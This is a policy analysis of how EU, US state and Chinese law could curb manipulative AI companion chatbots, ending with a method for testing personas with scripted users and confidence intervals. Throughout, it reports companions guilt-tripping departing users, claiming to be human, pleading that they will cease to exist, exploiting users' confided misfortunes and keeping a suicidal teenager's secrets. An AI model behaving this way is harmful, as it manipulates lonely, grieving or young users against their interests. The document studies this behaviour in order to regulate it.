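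The Directive also requires authorities to consider whether a trader exploited a misfortune that it knew about and that was serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. It would be a weak defence for the company to say that none of its employees knew about the divorce, because it built software to save such details and retrieve them at relevant moments. A stronger defence would be that the message didn't affect her decision. The authority could use a randomised comparison to test whether such messages affect the decisions of subscribers in general.

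This case is strong in theory, but courts have been demanding about what counts as undue influence online. In 2018 the Italian competition authority fined Facebook, partly for using default settings and warnings about turning them off to unduly influence people to share data with other apps. An Italian court annulled that part of the decision. A companion that tells the user once that it will miss them, while showing a working cancel button, would probably also be lawful.

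The most similar entry on the blacklist prohibits explicitly telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy unless the consumer buys. The prohibition applies even if the claim is true. EU lawmakers evidently considered it improper to use pity for the seller to make people buy.

A companion that says it will cease to exist if the user stops paying exploits the same pity, but the blacklist entry on the trader's livelihood doesn't quite fit. The character is not the trader and has no livelihood, and the user is deciding whether to keep a subscription, not whether to buy one. Authorities can't extend the blacklist by analogy, so they would have to prove undue influence or show that the statement was misleading. A new entry could prohibit companies from having a character say that it will suffer or cease to exist if the user leaves or stops paying. Authorities would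 then not have to prove that anyone gave in, or settle whether the character has feelings.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the Directive with a regulation. The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) keeps the existing tests and blacklist but adds rules on dark patterns, addictive design and other digital practices. According to its explanatory memorandum, the Directive predates today's attention economy, subscriptions and in-app purchases.

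A regulation applies directly throughout the EU, so it would replace 27 national versions of the same rules. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) identifies enforcement as the more important reason for the change. The Commission wants to handle some large cross-border cases itself, and it can enforce only rules that apply directly.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal. The new rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force, so AI companion companies probably won't have to comply before 2028.

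Under Article 3(3), continuing to use a service would be a transactional decision, so the rules would cover decisions about time as well as money. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, describe this as a clarification, because the Commission already interprets the Directive that way. It would still be useful against a companion that begs a user to stay up late chatting at no extra charge, since the authority could treat the choice to chat for ten more minutes as the decision that the companion distorted. The farewell experiments are close to direct evidence of such an effect.

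The authority would still have to show that the reply was unfair. That is easier if the reply makes the user feel guilty than if it arouses curiosity, because arousing curiosity is hard to describe as undue influence.

**Circumstances can make someone vulnerable.** Article 5(3) would extend protection beyond age, disability and credulity to any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome this recognition of situational vulnerability. A recent bereavement would probably qualify. Ordinary loneliness might not, because the authority would have to show that it was serious enough to impair judgement.

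Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that being vulnerable is apparently "no longer enough". *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) points out that exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect these weaknesses and adapt to them. This criticism applies particularly well to AI companions, whose users often describe their troubles in detail.

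Article 13 would prohibit harmful personalised pricing based on profiling when the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Companies would not have to collect extra data to find out, so an ordinary shop could often say it did not know. That would be harder for a companion company to claim if it raised the price of a voice call for a user who had just described her husband's funeral.

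Article 12 would similarly restrict advertising that relies on profiling minors or on sensitive data, such as health information. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's preferred option had included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves it out. An advertisement aimed at a user because she is heartbroken might therefore fall outside Article 12 if the company used no sensitive data.

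### Whether a conversation is an interface

Article 10 would prohibit companies from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in ways that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles a ban in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, but that ban covers only online platforms and excludes practices already subject to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Article 10 would apply to any company with an online interface.

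The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. EU consumer law already uses this definition in a rule on selling financial services, according to the text on Better Regulation, a legal information service. Article 10 would absorb that rule. If the definition carries over too, a companion app would count as an online interface, and its chat is the part people use most.

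A company could argue that the ban covers only buttons and menus, and that a sentence generated for one user is content. This argument is unconvincing when the conversation serves the same function as a button, as when a user types "cancel my plan" and the character handles the request. It is also unconvincing when the company has written instructions for how the character should respond to a goodbye, because those instructions are a design choice. The argument is stronger for a remark that a model made once or a character that another user wrote.

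Article 10 therefore probably covers manipulative dialogue that a company has shaped through instructions or training. EU lawmakers could remove the doubt by stating in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, that interfaces include generated conversation. Before the Commission published its text, a policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, had proposed the more thorough solution of widening the definition of a commercial practice to cover all the designs, influences and interactions that consumers encounter online. That would clearly include a companion's messages, but it would also bring much ordinary software behaviour under the law.

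The Digital Fairness Act would add ten dark patterns to the blacklist. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, an Italian news report on a leaked draft, lists them. Most concern online shopping, such as false claims that a product is popular or nearly sold out. Others fit companions fairly well:

- Making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up.
- Presenting the refusal of an offer as the wrong choice.
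- Constantly pressing people to reverse a choice they have already made.
- Sending deceptive notifications which suggest that somebody has contacted the user.

A character that keeps asking a departing subscriber to reconsider would match the entry on reversing a choice. The entry on notifications is harder to apply. If a notification reads "Emma sent you a photo", the company can reply that users know Emma is an AI character and that a photo is waiting in the app. The entry seems better suited to invented human admirers, like those JDI Dating used.

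The Commission could add dark patterns to the blacklist through delegated acts, which change details of a law without a full legislative procedure. If this power covers dialogue, the Commission could ban characters from claiming that they will suffer when the user leaves. Sibony and colleagues want the power to extend to the whole blacklist, including practices outside digital products. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog cautions that adding outright bans this way could raise a constitutional question, because only the EU's legislature can decide the essential elements of a law.

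### Addictive design

According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act addresses features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal gives autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions" as examples.

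Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news summary, reports that the AI interactions addressed in the Commission's leaked draft involve systems that use simulated relationships to keep users engaged for longer. Punto Informatico also reports specific rules for chatbots that simulate personal relationships. Article 17 is therefore the part of the proposal aimed most directly at companion personas.

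Its main requirement is modest, because companies would largely have to let users turn features off. Users would also have the right to disable pop-ups that encourage extra purchases, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). That could affect apps that interrupt a conversation with an upgrade offer.

A company can easily let users turn off notifications, daily rewards and relationship levels, but turning off the simulated relationship itself could leave them with a product they no longer want. An off switch would work best if it stopped the tactics that prolong conversations, such as pleading with users to stay after they say goodbye, and kept the character's warmth and memory. It should not impose the kind of change that distressed Replika's users.

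Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the Commission rejected having these features off by default, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in. These respondents chose to answer and already favoured regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of what most consumers want.

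There is a better argument for changing the default. Most people in Rainie and Husser's survey had customised nothing about their chatbot, and an off switch mainly helps people who have noticed a problem and looked for a solution. Leaving the tactics off until an adult turns them on would still let users choose a clingy character.

Domínguez de Olazábal also fears a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that annoy people and lead to calls for weaker rules. Companies could also cite the off switch as a legal defence for features that would otherwise count as manipulative, so lawmakers should state that the switch does not make such features lawful.

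The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, rejects addictive design as a category. Patrick Grady, its head of European technology policy, calls it "made-up" and argues that the Commission has no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction (quoted by ITIF (2026)). He adds that "compulsive" and "excessive" use could describe books and television. His criticism of the label is fair, and the evidence of addiction to companions in particular is weak. But an authority doesn't need a diagnosis of addiction to object to a design that keeps people talking after they have said goodbye.

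Before publication, the law firm Freshfields had warned in *The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act* that the EU might ban features users value and add to an already crowded set of digital rules. The off switch largely addresses the first concern, since users can keep the features they like. The second remains, because a single manipulative message could raise questions under consumer law, data protection law and the AI Act.

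BEUC supports the proposal, arguing in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* that the new rules would give people more control over the time and money they spend online. EDRi (2025) had asked for more than user control, arguing that companies build manipulation into their data systems and business models as well as their interfaces. A companion company could comply with the off-switch rule and still train its model to maximise engagement. Article 10 might cover the results of that training, but an authority would have to prove that they were manipulative.

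### Virtual currency and fines

Article 14 deals with the virtual currency that many companion apps sell. Companies would have to show the real-money price of any item sold for paid-for currency, so a user deciding whether to buy a dress for an avatar would see the price in euros as well as gems. In products directed at minors or known to have young users, the currency would be off for minors until a parent approved it.

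These rules would probably help companion users without affecting the relationship. An inspector can check compliance by opening the shop, without having to decide whether a character is too affectionate. National consumer authorities already endorsed real-money prices in their 2025 guidance on virtual currencies in games, but Article 14 would make the requirement explicit in law.

The proposal would also ban loot boxes for minors, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). Loot boxes are paid lotteries for virtual items, and Linky's card lottery works in much the same way. If the final rule covers only games, Linky could argue that it is exempt because it is a companion app.

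The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for certain large cross-border violations. For other cross-border cases, the national maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million when turnover data is unavailable. For Meta, 6% would be more than $10 billion. But the average companion app earns less than $500,000 a year, according to figures from the American Action Forum, so 6% would be less than $30,000, and an order to change the app would often matter more than the fine.

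Enforcement has also been slow. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argues that existing rules have failed because proving manipulation is too complicated and takes too long. A longer blacklist would help, since an authority only has to show that the conduct matches an entry. Article 10's general ban on manipulation would probably still lead to long arguments about individual characters and conversations.

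### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make informed decisions. Another covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

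That harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time. The company need not have intended it. These criteria fit emotional dependence, which may develop over months of conversations that seem harmless. But an extra month of subscription fees would hardly count as significant harm, and the largest companion trial found no average effect on adults' emotional health. An authority would have a stronger case if a companion isolated a teenager in crisis from people who could help.

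The ban on exploiting vulnerability has a limitation for companions, because the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 do not count loneliness as a social or economic situation. The Commission explains that anybody can experience loneliness, but adds that exploiting it may still fall under the ban on manipulative techniques. An authority would then have to prove that a technique was "purposefully" manipulative, which is difficult if a model learned the behaviour in training.

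Children have clearer protection because age is one of the listed vulnerabilities. The guidelines mention systems that simulate human emotions in ways that foster unhealthy attachment in children, though the requirement of significant harm still applies. No authority appears to have fined a companion company under either ban yet. The maximum penalty is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small companies.

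Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. The duty applies whether or not anyone is harmed, and passing a companion off as a human on a dating site would breach it. But a company that shows a clear notice on the first day has arguably met the duty, even if the character claims to be human a year later. The authority might then have to challenge that claim as misleading under consumer law.

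The law firm Goodwin (2025) observes that chatbots face only minimal obligations under the AI Act in most circumstances. Companies that avoid the Act's prohibited practices and disclose that they use AI can still choose how affectionate, needy or persistent to make a companion character.

### Italy's case against Replika

One of the EU's first major actions against a companion app was taken under data protection law. In February 2023, the Italian data protection authority issued an emergency order against Luka, the maker of Replika. Luka advertised the chatbot as a way to improve users' mood, which the authority considered risky for children and emotionally fragile people. New users needed to give little more than a name, email address and gender, and Replika had no effective way to keep minors out.

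In its final decision of April 2025, announced in May, the authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for its various uses of personal data and had given users an inadequate privacy notice. Luka had also failed to check users' ages although it claimed to exclude minors, and the checks it later introduced were deficient. The authority opened a separate investigation into how Luka used data to train the model behind Replika.

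The authority could act without proving that Replika had made anyone lonelier or more dependent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company has to justify its use of personal data, and it generally needs explicit consent to use sensitive data, such as the information about health and sex life that most companions collect in large amounts.

However, the decision did not establish that Replika's affection was manipulative. Luka could correct the privacy notice and improve the age checks while keeping the same persona.

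Data protection law could be more useful against a companion that exploits what users confide in it. The GDPR generally prevents a company from collecting information for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. A woman who mentions her divorce so that her companion can comfort her has not obviously agreed to let the company use it to stop her cancelling. An authority could inspect the software that retrieves memories and prohibit the company from using those memories in sales or cancellation messages. The companion could still refer to the divorce when she wants to talk about it.

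### The KIDS Act

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 would apply to AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access. Companies would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although the smallest companies would be exempt from monitoring.

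Article 14 also restricts how companions reach children. Social networks, video platforms and games could not turn on a built-in companion automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. Opting out would also have to be easy. These limits are more straightforward than the rule on dependency, because an inspector can see whether a companion is on by default.

The KIDS Act would not ban companionship for minors, so someone has to decide when attachment becomes dependency. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely, says it missed them and promises always to be there. Each message may look harmless, but together they may lead the child to rely on the companion instead of other people. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

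Roeingh also points out that Article 14 does not expressly address training. This gap may matter less than it seems, because the rule covers "system behaviours", so a company would be responsible for what its model does regardless of how the model learned to do it.

The strictest rule would by default bar companies from using information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it. The Commission argues that persistent memory lets systems accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. But Roeingh notes that a chatbot without memory might have no record that a child had disclosed suicidal thoughts the night before. The safety exception addresses this, although it means companies have to keep some of the most sensitive conversations.

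The memory rule may do less to prevent attachment than the Commission expects, because memory made little difference to most outcomes in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues. But memory may matter more to a child over a year than it did to adults over four weeks. The privacy argument for the rule is stronger, because a company that stores less of what children confide has less to sell, as the dispute over Character.AI's chats illustrates.

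## Laws written for companion chatbots and how compliance can be tested

American states have started passing laws specifically for AI companions. These laws list the conduct they prohibit, so an authority no longer has to show that a chatbot's clingy behavior is legally deceptive or unfair. The authority still has to establish what the chatbot does, which is difficult because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time.

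Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Since then, California and New York have each added a stricter second law. More will probably follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

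| Type of rule | Example | What an authority must show |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and crisis protocol | California SB 243; New York's 2025 law | The notice or protocol is missing |
| Reasonable measures to protect minors | Washington | The company did too little to prevent the listed behaviour |
| Measures that meet industry standards | Connecticut | The company did less than the industry's standards require |
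| Ban based on capability | California AB 1064 (vetoed) | The chatbot could foreseeably behave in a listed way |
| Listed persona features | New York S9051B | The chatbot had a listed feature for a user whom the company had not established to be an adult |
| Risk assessments and audits | California SB 1119 | The company skipped a required step or did not follow its own safeguards |

### Disclosure and crisis protocols

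The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires a company to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The company must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If it knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the companion is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content.

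According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early draft included a duty to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or from encouraging more use. The final law contains neither of these restrictions on persona design.

New York's first law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice even if nobody would be misled. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), companies must show or read it to users when an interaction begins, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that. They must also have a crisis protocol. The penalty can reach $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

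Rules that require a notice are easy to enforce, because an inspector can open the app and look for it. But a companion can display the notice and still beg the user to stay. Many users will also never see the three-hour reminder. Character.AI's users typically spend two hours a day on the platform, which is too short to trigger the reminder even in one sitting.

From July 2027, California will also publish how many crisis referrals each company makes. These numbers will be hard to interpret because a high count could mean that an app has many distressed users or that it is good at detecting them.

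### Whether reminders change anything

The experiments on persona design give little support to the assumption behind reminders, which is that people become attached partly because they forget they are talking to software. Participants in the farewell study and in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI, but the manipulative replies and warmer personas still affected them.

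A label can matter when people would otherwise assume that a human wrote the message. In a 2024 study, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard if they were told the reply came from an AI. This suggests that a first notice has some effect, but the experiment used single messages rather than relationships, so it doesn't show whether repeated notices continue to have an effect.

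Reminders that a companion isn't human could also do harm. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that the reminders may distress isolated users, some of whom confide in a companion because it isn't human. Their argument isn't an experimental result, but a company could test it by showing hourly reminders to a random half of its existing users and comparing the two groups' attachment, mood and time in the app after a month.

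The case for repeating the notice every hour depends on this, but the case for an initial notice doesn't, because people are entitled to know what they are talking to.

### Reasonable measures to protect minors

Most of the twelve laws add duties towards minors. According to Tobey and colleagues, these duties generally require "reasonable measures" against sexual content, emotional manipulation and features such as points that reward engagement.

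Washington's law takes effect in 2027. Its list of manipulative techniques includes simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation or delete an account. The law also requires companies to stop chatbots from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age.

Under a reasonable-measures rule, one bad reply doesn't prove a breach. The state has to show that the company should have done more. The standard is sensible for software that nobody can fully control, but it can lead to long disputes about how much is enough. Test results would shorten those disputes. For example, a company would struggle to argue that its measures were reasonable if it released characters that it knew guilt-tripped one in five teenagers who tried to end a chat.

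### Connecticut and the capability test

Under Connecticut's law as enacted, a company may offer a companion to minors if it has taken measures "that meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent certain harmful behaviour by the companion (Connecticut General Assembly, *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, 2026). Some summaries make the law sound stricter than it is. The law firm DLA Piper (2026), for example, quotes it as prohibiting companions for minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion "is capable of" such behaviour.

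A language model can write almost anything, so a strict capability test would come close to banning companions for minors. California's legislature passed such a test in 2025. The bill, AB 1064, would have allowed companion chatbots for children only if they were not foreseeably capable of the harms it listed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, warning that it might unintentionally stop minors from using these products at all.

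Connecticut's test has the opposite weakness, since it demands little if the industry standard is low. Among the five apps that manipulated departing users in the farewell study, the lowest rate was 13.5% of replies. If a court took current practice as the standard, an app with a rate of 12% might pass. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* adds that the law does not fully define terms such as "inappropriate emotional dependence."

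Two of Connecticut's other provisions also protect adults. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, including when asked, or from contradicting the notice that it is not. This would cover the Nastia character's claim to be human, and it might also cover the Oscar Wilde character's claim, even though nobody believes it.

The other rule covers subscriptions to AI products in general. Since October 2026, it has required sellers to tell customers in advance whether the seller can remove or reduce a product's functions. Replika's users had no such warning before its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play in 2023. A notice wouldn't have prevented their grief, but it might have made some of them reconsider paying for a year.

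### New York's twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not provide to minors. The table paraphrases each feature and gives examples of innocent behaviour that the ban on it might also prohibit.

| Feature | Main target | Innocent behaviour it might prohibit |
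|---|---|---|
| (a) Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | Deception and warmth | "I'm so happy for you" |
| (b) Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | Warmth | A chatbot calling itself "your maths tutor" |
| (c) Personal opinions or emotional appeals | Opinion and emotional pressure | Naming a favourite novel |
| (d) Flattery or sycophancy | Warmth and manipulation | Warm praise for a good essay |
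| (e) Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | Warmth | "That sounds frustrating" |
| (f) Using health or personal details from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | Memory | Remembering an allergy |
| (g) Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature | Deception | Little |
| (h) Other features that the attorney general identifies by regulation as simulating companionship or deceiving minors | Depends on the regulations | Depends on the regulations |
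| (i) Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug or alcohol abuse | Harm | Little |
| (j) Encouraging secrecy about the chatbot, isolation or avoidance of suitable help | Harm | Little |
| (k) Putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails | Harm | Little |
| (l) Sexually explicit content | Harm | Little |

Only the last four features are mainly about harm. They are the easiest to defend, because the transcripts in the lawsuits show what can happen when a chatbot keeps a suicidal teenager's secrets. Features (a) to (f) cover most of what defines a companion chatbot. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports the Future of Privacy Forum's observation that New York's 2025 law used unsolicited emotional questions to define an AI companion, and the 2026 law treats them as unsafe for minors.

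Legislators softened parts of the original proposal. The January version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have barred chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". It would also have let injured users sue, and courts would have presumed that a chatbot that encouraged self-harm had contributed to it. The final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

But the rule on flattery became broader. The January version covered only flattery that a chatbot put ahead of the user's safety, whereas the enacted version covers all flattery. Brinsa gives the Forum's example of a chatbot telling a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that," which some readers would consider encouragement and others prohibited flattery.

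New York's memory rule has the worst side effects. In another of the Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts, and the chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier message. The rule has no safety exception, even when a teenager has mentioned suicidal thoughts, whereas California's new law and the EU's proposed KIDS Act do. The attorney general could address this in guidance, but an amendment would be safer.

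The law also covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companions such as Replika. This breadth brings in the many people who confide in general assistants, but it also bars a homework helper from having personal preferences, such as a favourite novel.

The law prohibits features that produce a listed output "at any point" in an interaction, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Brinsa reports that the Forum considers it unclear whether one unexpected reply could make a company liable. If the law is read literally, almost every chatbot would eventually violate it.

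### California's audits

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027 and apply only to companies that let minors use their companions. It replaces SB 243's rules on minors but keeps that law's general notice and crisis protocol.

The text, published by CalMatters (2026), requires reasonable measures against fourteen behaviours. Several match tactics that researchers have documented in companion apps:

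- Discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often.
- Presenting gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship.
- Claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion.
- Expressing romantic interest.
- Encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.
- Praise out of proportion to the context.

A chatbot can still have opinions, ask how someone's day went and act as a friendly tutor. This list is better targeted than New York's because it mostly covers ways to exploit a relationship rather than signs that one exists.

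By default, a child's companion will have no memory of earlier conversations, send no push notifications, and limit the child to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. For 16- and 17-year-olds, companies can provide some memory if they have controls to stop it from weakening their safety measures. Unlike the earlier companion laws, the law also requires labels on advertisements shown to children and prohibits companies from using what a child says in a chat to target advertisements, except when the child expresses interest in a product during the session.

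Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion, a company must assess the risks to children and act on what it finds. An outside auditor must later check whether the company has followed the law, and sign the results under penalty of perjury. The company pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the audit report for cause, while the public gets only a high-level summary.

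The first audits are due in 2029, and companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Dedicated companion apps earn far less than that, so until then the audits will cover companies like Meta and OpenAI but almost none of the apps in which researchers found the worst farewells. The other duties still apply to small companies, but no independent auditor will have to check their compliance before 2032.

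Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children can sue over many of the violations if they suffer actual harm. Emotional harm counts only if the distress is serious, and financial harm only if the loss exceeds $1,000. These thresholds will prevent most children from suing when a companion only persuaded them to stay up late.

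### China's rules

China has proposed regulating emotional dependence in adults as well as children. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, companies could not design services with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction. They would have to watch for signs of dependence, remind users after two hours to take a break, and have a human take over when a user explicitly talks about suicide.

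The draft also requires an easy way to leave. When a user asks to stop, through a button or in words, the companion must stop and may not keep talking to hold the user back. Checking this is simpler than deciding which replies are manipulative, and a regulator could do it in minutes. The final rules may differ in detail.

The draft would require a guardian's consent for minors to use emotional companions and would bar companies from imitating an elderly user's relatives. The monitoring is the most troubling part for a democracy, because a company can't detect dependence without analysing its users' emotions, and the draft is part of a system that also censors what chatbots may discuss. The exit rule doesn't require this surveillance, so other countries could adopt it on its own.

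### Congress and pre-emption

The United States has no federal law on AI companions. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one of the best-known proposals, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI a year later.

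Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Companies that don't want to follow a dozen different statutes would like Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and his executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal to pre-empt them. But an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and this one said the proposal should leave lawful child-safety rules alone. The provisions protecting minors in California and New York therefore seem less likely to be pre-empted than rules protecting adults, such as Connecticut's ban on chatbots claiming to be human.

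### Objections and replies

Some objections to these laws concern who has to prove their age. New York's law requires companies to treat every user as a minor until they establish otherwise, and they can't just take an adult's word for it. An adult who refuses an age check gets the version for minors, which for a Replika user means no relationship with the chatbot. California lets companies either determine users' ages or apply the protections to everyone. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), app developers can largely rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system. Websites will probably need something stronger, such as facial analysis, an identity document or a cryptographic proof of age.

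The most serious drawback of these checks is the loss of privacy. A record linking a real name to an account full of sexual fantasies and marital complaints is more dangerous than one showing that somebody bought wine. New York tries to limit the risk by requiring companies to delete age data immediately and to offer at least one method that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. These are good safeguards if companies follow them, but Character.AI's attempt to sell users' chats without their further consent gives people reason to doubt that they will.

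Sepe (2026) argued for a technology trade association, in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, that New York should protect only children under 13, to avoid restricting teenagers' access to information. That limit would make compliance easier, but it would exclude teenagers like Sewell Setzer, who was 14, and Adam Raine, who was 16. A better approach is to vary the rules by age, as California does for chatbot memory.

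Critics also object that the definitions are too broad. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft would cover tutoring tools, language apps and coding assistants that pose none of the dangers of companions. The final law exempts research and technical tools, but only if they can't respond on other topics. Most tutors built on a general model can, so the objection still applies to them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Technology groups have also raised free-speech concerns.

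The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's objection to the EU's term "excessive use" applies equally to California's rule on "excessive praise". The rule will need examples before companies can follow it or inspectors can test compliance.

Supporters reply that the risk to children is too serious to wait for perfect definitions. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill in the state Assembly, cited Adam Raine's death. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously. Raine's death is a strong argument for the rules on suicide, secrecy and isolation, but a weaker one for the rules on opinions and compliments, which legislators could have dropped without weakening the others.

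Rules against warmth in chatbots may also deprive lonely teenagers of the short-term relief that a caring companion gave adults in the Harvard experiments. Nobody has shown that teenagers get the same relief, so New York should measure what happens when teenagers' chatbots become more formal.

### Testing a persona with scripted users

Regulators can enforce a rule on persona design only if they have evidence that someone has broken it. Complaints are a poor source of that evidence because users tend not to object to the most effective tactics. A regulator can instead set up test users, much as consumer agencies send mystery shoppers into stores.

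A state regulator that wants to know whether an app's characters make teenagers feel guilty for leaving would first write down what counts as guilt-inducing. "Sleep well, talk tomorrow" is fine, and "I'll miss you" probably is too, but "How can you leave me when you know I'm alone?" is guilt-inducing. The definition needs perhaps thirty examples, mostly borderline cases, and the regulator should publish it before testing any app.

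The staff would then open accounts registered as belonging to teenagers and run scripted conversations. Another AI model can play the user for a few exchanges, as one did in the farewell study, before the script ends with one of several ordinary goodbyes. The test should cover many characters, times of day and reasons for leaving. Staff would record each reply, the date and the app's version. Two people who don't know which app produced a reply would judge it separately, and a third would settle disagreements.

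Imagine that 12 of 400 farewells get a guilt-inducing reply. That is 3%, but another 400 farewells might give 8 or 17. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For a small percentage, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.03), n is the number of farewells (400) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is about 1.7% to 5.2%.

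The conclusion depends on the legal limit. If the limit is 1%, the whole interval lies above it, so the regulator has good evidence of a breach. If it is 2%, the app's rate looks too high but might be within the limit, so the regulator should test more. If it is 5%, the app is probably compliant, but the test isn't quite large enough to establish that. Quadrupling the test to 1,600 farewells would narrow the interval to about 2.3% to 4.0% if the rate stayed at 3%, which would settle both unclear cases.

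A chatbot that gives no guilt-inducing replies in a test may still give them occasionally. If a test of 400 farewells finds none, the upper end of the confidence interval for the true rate is nearly 1%. Flourish gave none in 200 farewells, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9%.

Even a small error rate among the people judging the replies can distort the results. Suppose 4 of 400 replies are harmful. If the judges catch all 4 but also wrongly flag one in fifty harmless replies, they will flag about 12 in total, three times the true number. Someone should therefore recheck every flagged reply before the state accuses a company.

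### What rate should count as a breach?

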